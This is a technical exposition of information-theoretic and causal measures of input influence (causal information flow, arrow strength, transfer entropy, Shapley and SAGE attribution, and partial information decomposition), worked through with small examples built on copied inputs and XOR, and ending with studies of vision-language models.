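I(A→B|do(S)) = Σ p(s) Σ p(a|do(s)) Σ p(b|do(a), do(s)) log₂ [ p(b|do(a), do(s)) / Σ p(a′|do(s)) p(b|do(a′), do(s)) ]

The flow covers every route from A to B if S is empty, and only the direct effect if S contains all the other variables. The weights p(a|do(s)) are how often A takes each value after someone sets S, so they can change if S influences A.

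### The copied input

Suppose a model has two input fields, A and C, and outputs the value of A. A is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the data, C always equals A because both fields copy the same entry on a form.

- *Mutual information from C.* Anyone who sees C knows the output, so I(C;Ŷ) = 1 bit. I(A;Ŷ) is also 1 bit.
- *Flow from A.* Setting A to 1 makes the output 1 with certainty. Under random setting, the output is 1 half of the time. The logarithm is log₂(1/0.5) = 1, and the same holds for 0, so the flow is 1 bit.
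- *Flow from C.* Setting C leaves A as it was, so the output is still 1 half of the time. The logarithm is log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the flow is 0 bits.
- *Flow from the output to A.* Overwriting the output does not change the input, so the flow is 0 bits.

Conditional mutual information does not solve the problem. Once we know C, A gives no further information about the output, and vice versa, so I(A;Ŷ|C) and I(C;Ŷ|A) are both zero. The information flow from A to the output with C fixed is still 1 bit.

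The flow from C depends on when the analyst changes C. If an earlier program had filled in field A by copying field C, changing C before that program ran would change the output, and the flow from C would be 1 bit. Changing C just before the model runs would still have no effect. To explain the model alone, an analyst should intervene on the fields that the model receives.

Ay and Polani also describe a variant that produces identical data. The output copies A when A and C agree, but is a coin toss when they disagree. Since A and C always agree in the data, the change doesn't affect any measure based on observation. With C fixed, the flow from A falls from 1 bit to 0.311 bits. By symmetry, the flow from C with A fixed is now also 0.311 bits.

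Causal information flow is much better suited to questions about a model's output than to questions about the true label. For example, editing an accident report does not change what happened at the building site, so the flow from the report to the true label is zero, however much the report reveals about the accident.

### Inputs that work only together

Now let A and B be independent fair bits and let the output be A XOR B, which is 1 when they differ. If we set A and let B vary, the output is 1 half of the time whichever value we choose, so the flow from A is 0 bits. If we hold B fixed, setting A determines the output, and the flow is 1 bit. Both values are correct, so a report of the flow must state which inputs were held fixed. How to divide the single bit between A and B is a separate attribution problem.

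Holding a variable fixed can also reduce a flow. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a sender passes one symbol directly to the receiver and another through an intermediary. Fixing the intermediary blocks the second symbol, so the flow falls to the entropy of the first. They compare measuring information flow to putting dye in a river, but note that the comparison fails for an XOR. Fixing one of its inputs can raise the flow from zero to 1 bit, while blocking one branch of a river doesn't make more water reach the end.

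### Rare but decisive inputs

Suppose a report has an emergency flag that is on 1% of the time, and a model outputs "urgent" exactly when it is on. The flag completely determines the output, but the flow from it is only

0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.081 bits

This is the entropy of the flag. No input can have a flow larger than its own entropy, so a rare event always gets a low value. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, give the example of a lottery. Winning greatly changes how much a person spends, but so few people win that the lottery as a whole has almost no mutual information with spending.

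They propose a separate value for each setting of the input:

effect of x = D( p(Y|do(x)) ‖ Σ p(x′) p(Y|do(x′)) )

This measure compares the outcome after setting x with the outcome when the input varies as usual. Turning the flag on has an effect of 6.644 bits, and turning it off has one of 0.0145 bits. Schamberg and colleagues prove that the average of these effects, weighted by how often each value occurs, is Ay and Polani's flow. For a person asking about one urgent report, 6.644 bits is more relevant than the average.

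Another option is to choose the input frequencies that maximize mutual information. This maximum is the channel capacity, which for the flag is 1 bit, reached when the flag is on half of the time. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) describe capacity as potential influence and mutual information as factual influence. They prefer to measure factual influence, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. That is less of a problem when an analyst can run the model on any input.

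### When flow equals mutual information

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) prove in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* that information flow equals mutual information in their explanation method. The method trains a second model to generate realistic images from a few independent factors, such as colour and shape, and to make some of those factors strongly affect the classifier's output. Because the factors are independent, observing one gives no information about the others, so p(ŷ|do(factor)) = p(ŷ|factor) and the two formulas are the same.

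If a model's inputs are independent, an analyst can therefore calculate the flow from each one using ordinary records. Independence removes the undeserved credit that C received as a copy of A, but the analyst still has to choose what to hold fixed. In the XOR example, A's mutual information and flow are both 0 bits when B varies. Conditioning on B raises the mutual information to 1 bit, and holding B fixed raises the flow to 1 bit.

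Independence is enough to make the two measures equal, but it isn't required. In the copied-input example, A has 1 bit of both measures even though C is an exact copy. The measures are also equal for the input as a whole, because nothing outside it influences both the input and, by a separate route, the output. For a deterministic classifier, the flow from the whole input is therefore also H(Ŷ), whether or not its answers are right.

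The words in a report are rarely independent of each other, and neither are the pixels in an image. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore learn new factors that are independent, but warn that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling decisions. If the learned factors describe the images badly, the mutual information may not measure the effect of anything in the original data.

### What should a measure of causal strength satisfy?

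Janzing and colleagues criticise causal information flow on the basis of five postulates about the strength of arrows in a causal graph:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them must still be consistent with the dependencies in the data.
- If the whole graph is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
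- The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, every subset of it has zero strength too.

For XOR, the flow from A violates a postulate whether or not we set B. If B varies, the flow is zero, which is below the fourth postulate's lower bound, I(A;Ŷ|B), of 1 bit. If we set B, the flow violates the third postulate. Suppose A copies B but makes an error one time in ten. After we set B, A still matches it nine times in ten, so A varies little and its flow is only 0.469 bits. If B copies A instead, with the same error rate, setting B does not affect A, and the flow is 1 bit. The joint distribution and the model are the same in both cases.

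Their alternative is to cut the arrow from A to the output and feed the open end with random values that have the same frequencies as A:

strength of A → Ŷ = Σ p(a, b, ŷ) log₂ [ p(ŷ|a, b) / Σ p(a′) p(ŷ|a′, b) ]

For a vaccine, cutting the arrow means giving the same number of doses to people at random, regardless of their age or wishes. In the XOR example, the strength of A's arrow is 1 bit whichever bit copies the other. With the 10% error rate, 0.469 bits of this is conditional mutual information, and the other 0.531 bits is the part that conditional mutual information misses because A and B are correlated. In the copied-input example, A has a strength of 1 bit and C has none.

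The objection about which bit copies the other matters less for a model's input fields. If an analyst sets the fields after the data exist, changing one field does not change another, so p(a|do(b)) = p(a) and the flow from A with B fixed is 1 bit in both cases. The objection matters more when the intervention takes place in the world, where one input may influence another.

The fifth postulate is questionable for measuring a total effect. Schamberg and colleagues consider a birth control pill that directly raises the risk of blood clots but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancel exactly, taking the pill does not change the risk, and the flow from the pill is zero. Under the postulate, however, the arrows together cannot have zero strength if one of them has nonzero strength. Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates,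 and their measure describes how much a connection matters, not the total effect of setting a variable.

The two measures can also differ when both describe a direct effect, because they weight the combinations of inputs differently. In the variant where the output is a coin toss whenever A and C disagree, setting A has an effect of 0.415 bits if it agrees with C and 0.208 bits if it does not. The flow with C fixed weights these two cases equally, which gives 0.311 bits. The strength of the arrow averages over the observed combinations, in which A and C always agree, so it is 0.415 bits. An analyst who distrusts a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs has a reason to prefer the strength of the arrow, though calculating it still uses disagreeing pairs to work out what happens after the cut.

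Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, conclude that several notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons. They give the example of three authors who each add a section to a document and pass it on. The last author has the most influence if influence is measured by intervention, because they could have changed everything, but they contributed only one section. The paper's measure counts only what a variable adds to what it inherited, so field A in the copied-input example contributes nothing, because it only passes on the entry from the form.

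### A measure that keeps the observed inputs

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) proposes a measure that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. It addresses the symmetry of mutual information by distinguishing real channels from hypothetical ones. We can always calculate p(x|ŷ) from p(ŷ|x) and imagine a channel that turns outputs into inputs. Mutual information is the same in reverse because it describes this "ghost" channel, which does not exist in the system.

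Ghost channels also explain why C gets credit. The probability p(ŷ|c) describes a channel from C to the output, but the model contains no such channel. Ay's correction has three steps:

1. Put two values of C in the same group if the model responds to them identically for every value of A.
2. Replace p(ŷ|c) by the probability of ŷ given only the group that contains c.
3. Calculate the mutual information with this new probability.

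In the copied-input example, changing C never changes the model's output, so C's values 0 and 1 belong to the same group. Knowing the group gives no information, so C contributes 0 bits. The measure also satisfies a chain rule, so the contribution of C plus the contribution of A given C equals the mutual information between both inputs together and the output, which here is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

This measure requires no intervention on the inputs, but it does require knowing how the model would respond to pairs that never occur, such as A = 0 with C = 1, and observational data alone cannot provide that. The grouping also separates two values of an input however slightly the model's responses to them differ. Suppose the model outputs A with certainty when A and C agree, but makes an error one time in a thousand when they disagree. The model now responds to C, so C = 0 and C = 1 belong to different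 groups, and C's contribution rises from 0 bits to the full 1 bit of mutual information, while Ay and Polani's flow from C stays close to zero.

With three or more inputs, the chain rule requires a further adjustment to the groups, and Ay gives two ways to make it. For a model that adds up its inputs, one way restores the ordinary conditional probabilities, and the other assigns no contribution to any set of inputs except the full set.

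### Causal entropy

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, study a measure of control. Causal entropy is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone sets X, and causal information gain is the fall from the original uncertainty:

causal information gain = H(Y) − Σ p(x) H(Y|do(x))

The person applying the measure chooses the frequencies p(x) of the settings. If these are the natural frequencies, the gain differs from Ay and Polani's flow only in the entropy from which it subtracts the same sum. The gain uses the entropy of Y before any intervention, while the flow uses the entropy of Y when X is set at random.

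The gain can be negative, because an intervention can disrupt a regular system. Suppose two bits, A and B, are always equal and the model outputs A XOR B. The output is always 0, so its entropy is zero. Setting A breaks the connection between the bits and makes the output random, so the gain is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. The flow from A is 0 bits if B varies and 1 bit if B is fixed.

The data processing inequality can also fail for causal information gain. In an example by Simoes and colleagues, X takes two values equally often. The first makes Y equal to 1 or 2 at random, the second makes it 3, and Z records only whether Y is 3. If we always set X to its first value, the entropy of Y falls from 1.5 bits to 1, a gain of 0.5 bits, and the entropy of Z falls from 1 bit to 0, a gain of 1 bit. X has more control over Z, the more distant variable, than over Y. If we set X to each value equally often, the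 gain is 1 bit for both Y and Z, so the failure here comes from using only one setting.

The following table compares the measures, in bits, when changing one input field does not change the other:

| Input and model | Mutual information | Flow, other input varying | Flow, other input fixed | Arrow strength | Ay's later measure | Causal information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, output copies A, C equals A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
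| C, output copies A, C equals A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, XOR of independent bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, XOR of equal bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

All the causal measures agree that C contributes nothing. They disagree about XOR, where the effect of one input depends on the other.

### Following time order without intervening

For processes that unfold in time, transfer entropy and directed information use the order of events in place of interventions. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

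T(X→Y) = I(past of X; next Y | past of Y)

Directed information, a measure due to James Massey, adds up similar terms over n steps:

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁, …, X_t; Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1})

Transfer entropy and directed information can differ between the two directions, but both are still calculated from observed frequencies. Ay and Polani show how this can miss a causal influence. Two processes, X and Y, copy each other at every step, starting from (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability, so each alternates between 0 and 1. Each process's own past predicts its next value perfectly, and the other process adds no information. The transfer entropy is therefore zero in both directions, as is every term of the directed information after the first step.

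Setting the current value of Y, however, determines the next value of X. The flow is 1 bit, whether or not we hold the current value of X fixed. If each process reversed its own previous value and ignored the other, the observations would be identical but the flow would be zero.

Ay and Polani state that the flow is 1 bit when X's entire past is fixed, but this is correct only at the first step. At later steps, the current value of Y is a copy of an earlier value of X, so fixing X's past also fixes Y and leaves no flow. Janzing and colleagues found the same weakness in the XOR example.

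Transfer entropy can also be positive where there is no influence. Let W be a series of fair coin tosses that X repeats one step later and Y two steps later. X predicts the next value of Y perfectly, and Y's own past does not help, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. Setting X would not change Y. Lizier and Prokopenko likewise found transfer entropy between cells two places apart in their cellular automaton, although an influence can cross only one cell per step.

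*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) identifies another ambiguity in transfer entropy. It is 1 bit both when Y copies a random X and when the next Y is the XOR of the previous X and Y, although in the XOR case X alone predicts nothing. The paper proposes measuring what X alone contributes by how many bits of secret key two people could agree on if one saw X's past and the other saw Y's present, and an eavesdropper saw Y's past. This gives 1 bit for copying and 0 bits for XOR. The measure cannot exceed the transfer entropy, so it is zero when two processes copy each other, because the transfer entropy is zero there too.

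Despite these problems, transfer entropy can approximate causal information flow when nobody can intervene. When Lizier and Prokopenko conditioned on the cell's last 16 states, their transfer entropies were far below the flow of 0.523 bits. They obtained 0.521 bits by conditioning on only the cell's most recent state and the other neighbour. To measure causal effect, it is therefore best to condition only on past states that directly influence the next one.

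*Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) applies directed information to causal graphs. It shows that the directed information from the remaining variables to the ones we plan to set measures how far observing those variables differs from setting them. If it is small, observation is a good substitute for an experiment. In the copied-input example, observing C differs greatly from setting it, because the form entry influences both C and A.

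### Two senses of direction

Usable information and causal information flow both depend on direction, and they can be larger in opposite directions. Suppose a program calculates the parity of a number from 0 to 3. Setting the number determines the parity, but overwriting the parity does not change the number, so the flow is 1 bit from number to parity and 0 bits in reverse. With logistic predictors, however, the parity has more usable information about the number than the number has about the parity.

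Replacing the logistic predictors with lookup tables removes the difference in usable information but leaves the flow unchanged, because the program is the same. If the program instead chose a parity first and then drew a number with that parity, the flow would be 0 bits from number to parity and 1 bit from parity to number. Usable information would stay the same as long as all the numbers remained equally common.

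## Dividing the total among the parts of an input

An information measure gives a value for the whole input and for any group of its parts, but it does not determine how much of the total belongs to each part. In the XOR of two independent fair bits, neither bit alone has any mutual information with the result, while the pair has 1 bit. An analyst needs a separate rule to divide that information between the two.

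### Three rules for sharing credit

Suppose an input has three parts, A, B and C, where A and B are independent fair bits and C is a copy of A. The label Y is A XOR B. Let v(S) be the information that a group of parts S provides about Y. If we measure information as mutual information, v(S) is 1 bit when S contains B and at least one of A and C, and 0 otherwise.

Three common rules turn these values into a score for a part i:

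- *Credit alone* is v({i}), the information that the part gives to a predictor that has nothing else.
- *Credit given the rest* is v(all parts) − v(all parts except i), the information that the part adds when the predictor already has everything else.
- The *Shapley value*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is the average amount that the part adds over all the orders in which a predictor could receive the parts.

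Alone, each of the three bits gets 0. Given the rest, B adds 1 bit, while A and C add nothing because each can replace the other. The Shapley value takes all six orders into account:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

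With d parts, we can get the same averages without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. For A, the only group that gives a non-zero term is {B}. Its weight is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

Covert and colleagues describe when the two simpler rules fail. If two parts are perfectly correlated, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant given the rest. If two parts are useful only in combination, both look unimportant alone. In the example, adding a copy of B to the input would reduce every part's credit given the rest to 0, although the input would still determine the label.

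The Shapley value avoids both failures. Its values always add up to the total, parts that always add the same amount get equal credit, and a part that never adds anything gets none. It is the only rule that meets these conditions and two further ones on how credit changes when v changes.

Meeting these conditions does not make the Shapley values easy to interpret. B's value is 2/3 of a bit, but B adds either 0 or 1 bit in each order. Covert and colleagues describe the values as the best additive approximation to v under a particular weighting of the groups. The approximation is poor here because adding up the Shapley values predicts 2/3 of a bit for B alone and 1/3 of a bit for A and C together, while v is 0 for both.

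The result also depends on how the analyst splits the input. Without the copy C, A and B would get 1/2 each. With A and eight copies of it, B would get 9/10, and the nine identical bits would share the remaining 1/10. Scoring a report word by word and adding up the scores within each sentence can therefore give a different division from scoring whole sentences.

An analyst also cannot tell from the values which parts are safe to discard. A and C have the same small value, and removing either one alone loses no information, but removing both loses the entire bit. Sarpong and Commey warn that using Shapley values to select features is a separate modelling decision, and cite counterexamples in which the values are unsuitable for it.

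### Conditional usable information

For mutual information, the amount that a part adds to a known group is the conditional mutual information. *Conditional probing* defines the equivalent for usable information. Let K be the parts that the predictor knows, and let ā be a constant that stands in for all the others. The restricted entropy is

H_V(Y|K) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[k, ā](y)

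and the conditional usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X→Y|K) = H_V(Y|K) − H_V(Y|K, X)

The family V must satisfy a version of optional ignorance for several inputs. For any predictor in V and any fixed values of the unknown parts, V must also contain a predictor that always gives the results the first one gives at those values, whatever values the unknown parts actually take. Neural networks with a frozen, random first layer do not meet this condition, because that layer mixes the parts and training cannot separate them. If the condition holds, conditional usable information is never negative.

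Gains added in sequence always sum to the total. For the order A, B, C:

I_V(A→Y) + I_V(B→Y|A) + I_V(C→Y|A, B)
= [H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|A)] + [H_V(Y|A) − H_V(Y|A, B)] + [H_V(Y|A, B) − H_V(Y|A, B, C)]
= H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|A, B, C)

Each intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels when the gains are added. This cancellation holds for any family and any order, but the individual gains depend on the order. With lookup tables, B has a gain of 1 bit in the order A, B, C, and A and C have gains of 0. In the order B, C, A, C has the gain of 1 bit, and A and B have gains of 0.

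*Conditional probing* uses the measure to study what a language model's layers add to its input layer. Researchers had often trained separate probes on a layer and on the input layer and subtracted one result from the other, which can hide what the layer contributes. In the example, subtracting A's usable information from B's gives 0 − 0 = 0 bits even with lookup tables, although B adds 1 bit to a predictor that already has A. The conditional method compares a probe on the input layer with a probe on both layers together.

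The 2021 experiments used ELMo and RoBERTa, which newer language models have long since replaced. When a probe predicted parts of speech from ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above the input and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent decline therefore came from information that the input layer already held. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information missing from the input layer also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

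In theory the conditional value cannot be lower than the subtracted one, because a probe on both layers can ignore the input layer. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, however, the conditional estimate was 0.17 bits and the subtracted one was 0.18. Imperfect training or a finite sample can produce a gap that small, so other differences of 0.01 bits may also be estimation error.

Conditioning by subtraction also differs from fitting a separate predictor for each value of the known part. Suppose an analyst fits one logistic regression on B for cases with A = 0 and another for cases with A = 1. The label equals B in one group and the opposite of B in the other, so each regression predicts it perfectly and B contributes 1 bit. A single logistic regression on A and B gains nothing from B. Fitting separate predictors enlarges the family by allowing combinations that the original family cannot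 express.

### Changing the predictors

With logistic regression on the raw bits, every rule gives every part 0. The average value of each bit is the same for both labels, so the best weights are all zero and no group of bits lowers the loss.

Logistic regression can learn XOR if it also gets a product of two bits, because A XOR B = A + B − 2AB. An analyst who supplies both AB and BC treats A and its copy alike. An analyst who supplies only AB does not, because the predictor cannot then combine B with C. In the table, a product is available only when the predictor has both of its bits, and each cell lists the credit for A, B and C in that order:

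| Measure | Alone | Given the rest | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Logistic regression, raw bits | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Logistic regression, with AB and BC | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Logistic regression, with AB only | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The rule of division and the measure are therefore separate choices, and an analyst should report both. The rule varies along each row, and the information to be divided varies down each column. Either choice can produce a zero. B scores 0 when scored alone because of the rule, and it scores 0 under logistic regression on raw bits because of the predictors.

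The analyst could also count the product AB as a separate part. With logistic regression, AB then has a Shapley value of 0.661 bits, B has 0.224, and A and C have 0.057 each. Most of the credit goes to AB, which is not in the original input, and the Shapley formula does not determine how to divide that credit among the input bits.

### SAGE: sharing a fall in loss

SAGE, the method that Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the Shapley value to the fall in a model's average loss:

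v_f(S) = average of ℓ(f_∅, y) − average of ℓ(f_S(x_S), y)

Here f_S(x_S) is the model's average prediction over all inputs that contain the known values x_S, weighted by how likely they are given those values. When no parts are known, f_∅ is the model's average prediction over all the data. SAGE divides v_f for the whole input, which measures this model's predictive success, not its output.

Under log loss, the total equals mutual information if the model gives the true probabilities p(y|x). For any group S of known parts, averaging p(y|x) over the unknown parts gives p(y|x_S), the true probability given only the known parts. The average loss is H(Y|X_S), so v_f(S) = H(Y) − H(Y|X_S) = I(X_S;Y). Each SAGE value is therefore a weighted average of conditional mutual informations and cannot be negative.

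For other models, the total measures only what the particular model gains. Suppose a model reads A and B and assigns the true label a probability of 0.9. Its total is 0.848 bits, the same as the accurate parity predictor's. SAGE assigns 0.565 bits to B and 0.141 bits each to A and C. For a backwards model, which assigns the true label a probability of 0.1, the total and all three values are negative.

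C gets credit because it is a copy of A, even though the model doesn't use it. The published algorithm draws the unknown parts independently of the known ones, which changes the values to 0.424 bits each for A and B and 0 for C, while the total stays at 0.848 bits. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut changes the quantity being divided, bringing it closer to the model's mechanism but losing its connection with mutual information.

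The algorithm also does not go through every group of parts, since 20 parts already form more than a million groups. It repeatedly draws a case and a random order, adds the parts one at a time in that order and records how the loss changes. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of draws. For a perfect predictor of Y in the XOR example, a thousand draws would estimate A's value of 1/6 bit with a standard error of about 0.012 bits.

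### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition replaces the single score for each part with several quantities that describe how the parts share information. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed it in 2010. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two letters. If both contain the same message, they are redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, they are synergistic, because reading the message requires both.

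For two sources X₁ and X₂, the decomposition has four terms: redundant information R, which either source provides; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information S, which requires both. They must satisfy three equations:

- I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

These equations give the first source a credit of U₁ + R when it is considered alone and U₁ + S when the other source is given. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, U₁ + (R + S)/2. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) prefers conditional to unconditional mutual information for choosing features because the conditional measure includes synergy and excludes redundancy.

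The Shapley value does not distinguish redundancy from synergy. If Y is A XOR B, A and B each get half the total because neither is useful alone. If Y equals A and C is a copy of A, then A and C also get half each, because either is enough to determine Y. An analyst with only one of the two inputs would have no information about Y in the first case but complete information in the second.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show that even knowing every value v(S) may not be enough to separate such effects. They use squared error instead of log loss, so v(S) is the share of variance that the best predictor explains. In one case, Y is the sum of two independent normal variables. In another, the variables have a correlation of 0.5 and Y also includes √6 times their product. In both cases, each variable explains half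 of the variance and together they explain all of it, because in the second case the gain from the interaction exactly offsets the overlap from the correlation.

To separate a part's own effect from its interaction with the other parts, one can fit the best predictor that adds a function of that part to a function of all the others. Whatever this predictor misses is the contribution of the interaction. On a dataset of about 6,500 wines, residual sugar was among the most important properties when the others were already known, but mostly through its combination with them. Citric acid seemed irrelevant when the others were known, although it was one of the best predictors alone.

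This method can miss that one part of an input could replace another. In the XOR example with the copy, it compares A with the pair B and C, which predicts Y perfectly. A's separate contribution, interaction term and dependence term are then all 0, even though A could replace C.

*Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports three numbers for each feature instead of one: its mutual information with the target, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant.

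### The dispute over the definition

The three equations do not determine the four terms, so a decomposition needs another definition. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) gives an example in which a message has three independent bits. The first observer sees the first two bits and the third XORed with a coin toss, and the second observer sees the second bit and the coin toss. Intuitively, the first bit is unique to the first observer, the second is redundant and the third is synergistic. But the equations also allow 2 bits of unique information for the first observer, 1 for the second, and no redundancy or synergy.

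One widely used definition considers every joint distribution that preserves each source's own joint distribution with the target. It defines the unique information of X₁ as the lowest value of I(X₁;Y|X₂) among these distributions. For A XOR B, each input bit is independent of Y on its own, so one of these distributions makes all three variables independent. The lowest value is therefore 0, and the whole bit of information about Y is synergy. Liardi and colleagues report criticisms that this definition can overestimate redundancy and covers only two sources.

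Their review counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus. Much of the disagreement goes back to a simple case in which the target is a pair of independent bits and each source is one of them. The equations require R = S here and allow any value from 0 to 1 bit. Williams and Beer's original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, because each source provides the same amount of information about every outcome. Critics replied that the sources provide equal amounts of different information, so the redundancy should be 0.

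The opposing view is that independent sources can be redundant. If we rename the four pairs w, x, y and z, the target no longer looks like two copied bits, and each source rules out two of the four outcomes. Both sources can rule out the same outcome, which is a form of overlap. Defenders of this view count that overlap as redundancy because changing names should not change an information measure. The alternative is to let the measure depend on the labels, which mutual information does not.

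With three sources, intuitive requirements can contradict each other. Let the sources be two independent bits and their XOR, and let the target be all three. Suppose that no term can be negative, and that two independent sources have no redundancy when the target is a copy of both. Any two of these sources are independent and determine the whole target, so no two of them share information about it. Each source's bit is also available from the other two together, which puts 1 bit in each of three separate terms. These terms add up to 3 bits, but the target has only 2. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) attributes the contradiction to the requirement that the terms add up to the total, and proposes a different summation rule for three variables.

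Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, finds another conflict, between two ways to account for a source we already know. One is to keep the original decomposition, remove the terms that the known source provides, and regroup the remaining terms. The other is to compute a new decomposition for each value of the known source and average the results. Gutknecht proves that with three or more sources, no decomposition without negative terms makes the two agree in every case.

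In his counterexample, K and Y are independent fair bits, and two other sources are the larger and the smaller of K and Y. If K is 0, the larger equals Y and the smaller is always 0. If K is 1, the smaller equals Y and the larger is always 1. Once we know K, only one source is informative, so the two share no information about Y. Without K, each has 0.311 bits of information about Y, and together they have 0.5 bits. If no term is negative, they must share at least 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.5 = 0.123 bits (the figures are rounded). K alone has no information about Y, so it cannot provide this shared information, and removing K's terms does not reduce it.

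Some researchers avoid these conflicts by allowing negative terms, which they interpret as misinformation about the target. This makes the terms harder to read as shares of a total.

Despite the dispute, the XOR example with a copy has only one decomposition without negative terms. B alone provides no information, and neither does the pair A and C, so every term available from either must be 0. The pairs A and B, B and C, and all three bits together each provide 1 bit. The two informative pairs must therefore provide the same bit, because otherwise the total would exceed 1 bit. Of the 18 terms in a three-source decomposition, only the term for information available from either of these pairs is not 0. This term shows that B is essential and that A and C can replace each other, which the Shapley values of 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for A and C do not show.

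### Images and text

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, decomposed the information that an image and a question provide about a model's own prediction. The results therefore describe influence on the output, not information about the correct answer. They studied 26 openly available models, the newest from 2025, on four multiple-choice datasets. To estimate what a model would predict from the image or the question alone, they replaced the other with random noise of the same average and spread.

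Redundancy and information unique to the image were consistently small. It is unsurprising that the image contributed little unique information, since an image seldom determines the answer when the model has not seen the question. Synergy made up a larger share on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture. Synergy was lower and information unique to the text was higher on PMC-VQA, a medical dataset, and on Reefknot, another test of hallucination.

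Models with more synergy were usually more accurate on the first two datasets:

| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Total information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | 0.157 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.266 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.559 | 0.400 |

The figures are rank correlations across the 26 models. The strongest evidence for the decomposition comes from POPE, where accuracy correlates strongly with synergy but only weakly with the total. On PMC-VQA, the total correlates with accuracy more strongly than synergy does. The last column comes from a separate test in which Xiu and colleagues removed the image. It supports their interpretation of synergy as reliance on the image, most clearly on the first two datasets.

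They also retrained LLaVA-1.5, an older model, and measured it at several stages. Synergy stayed low while the model learned to align image and text representations, and rose when it learned to follow instructions about images.

Xiu and colleagues describe their results as correlational. Their method needs a fixed list of answers, so it does not cover free-form responses. Its terms depend on how the models react to noise and on the choice of decomposition, which here is based on the lowest conditional mutual information.

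### Separating the function from the inputs

*Functional Information Decomposition* (Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues, 2026) argues that decomposing observed data doesn't separate how a system turns inputs into outputs from which inputs happened to occur. Suppose a device with two binary inputs outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). If we never see (1, 1), we can't tell from the data whether the device computes OR or XOR. But when all four inputs are equally common, OR has 0.189 bits of synergy and XOR has 1 bit.

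Their method evaluates the function on every combination of inputs, all equally common. The inputs are then independent, and the total divides into what each input provides alone and a remainder, which is the synergy:

I(X;Y) = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) + synergy

For OR, this is 0.811 = 0.311 + 0.311 + 0.189 bits. If some combinations are missing from the data, the method samples many functions that fit the observations and reports the range of results. For the unknown device, synergy lies between 0.189 and 1 bit. In a study of seven genes that predict resistance to a cancer drug, the records of 536 cell lines covered all but four of the 128 possible patterns.

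The XOR example with a copy then has two decompositions. If C can never differ from A, Bohm and colleagues would merge the two into one input, which leaves pure synergy between that input and B. If C is a separate field that happened to match A in the data, the function is also defined for cases where they differ. If the function ignores C in those cases, C contributes nothing and all the synergy is between A and B. The analyst cannot tell from the data which description is right and has to know how the system works.

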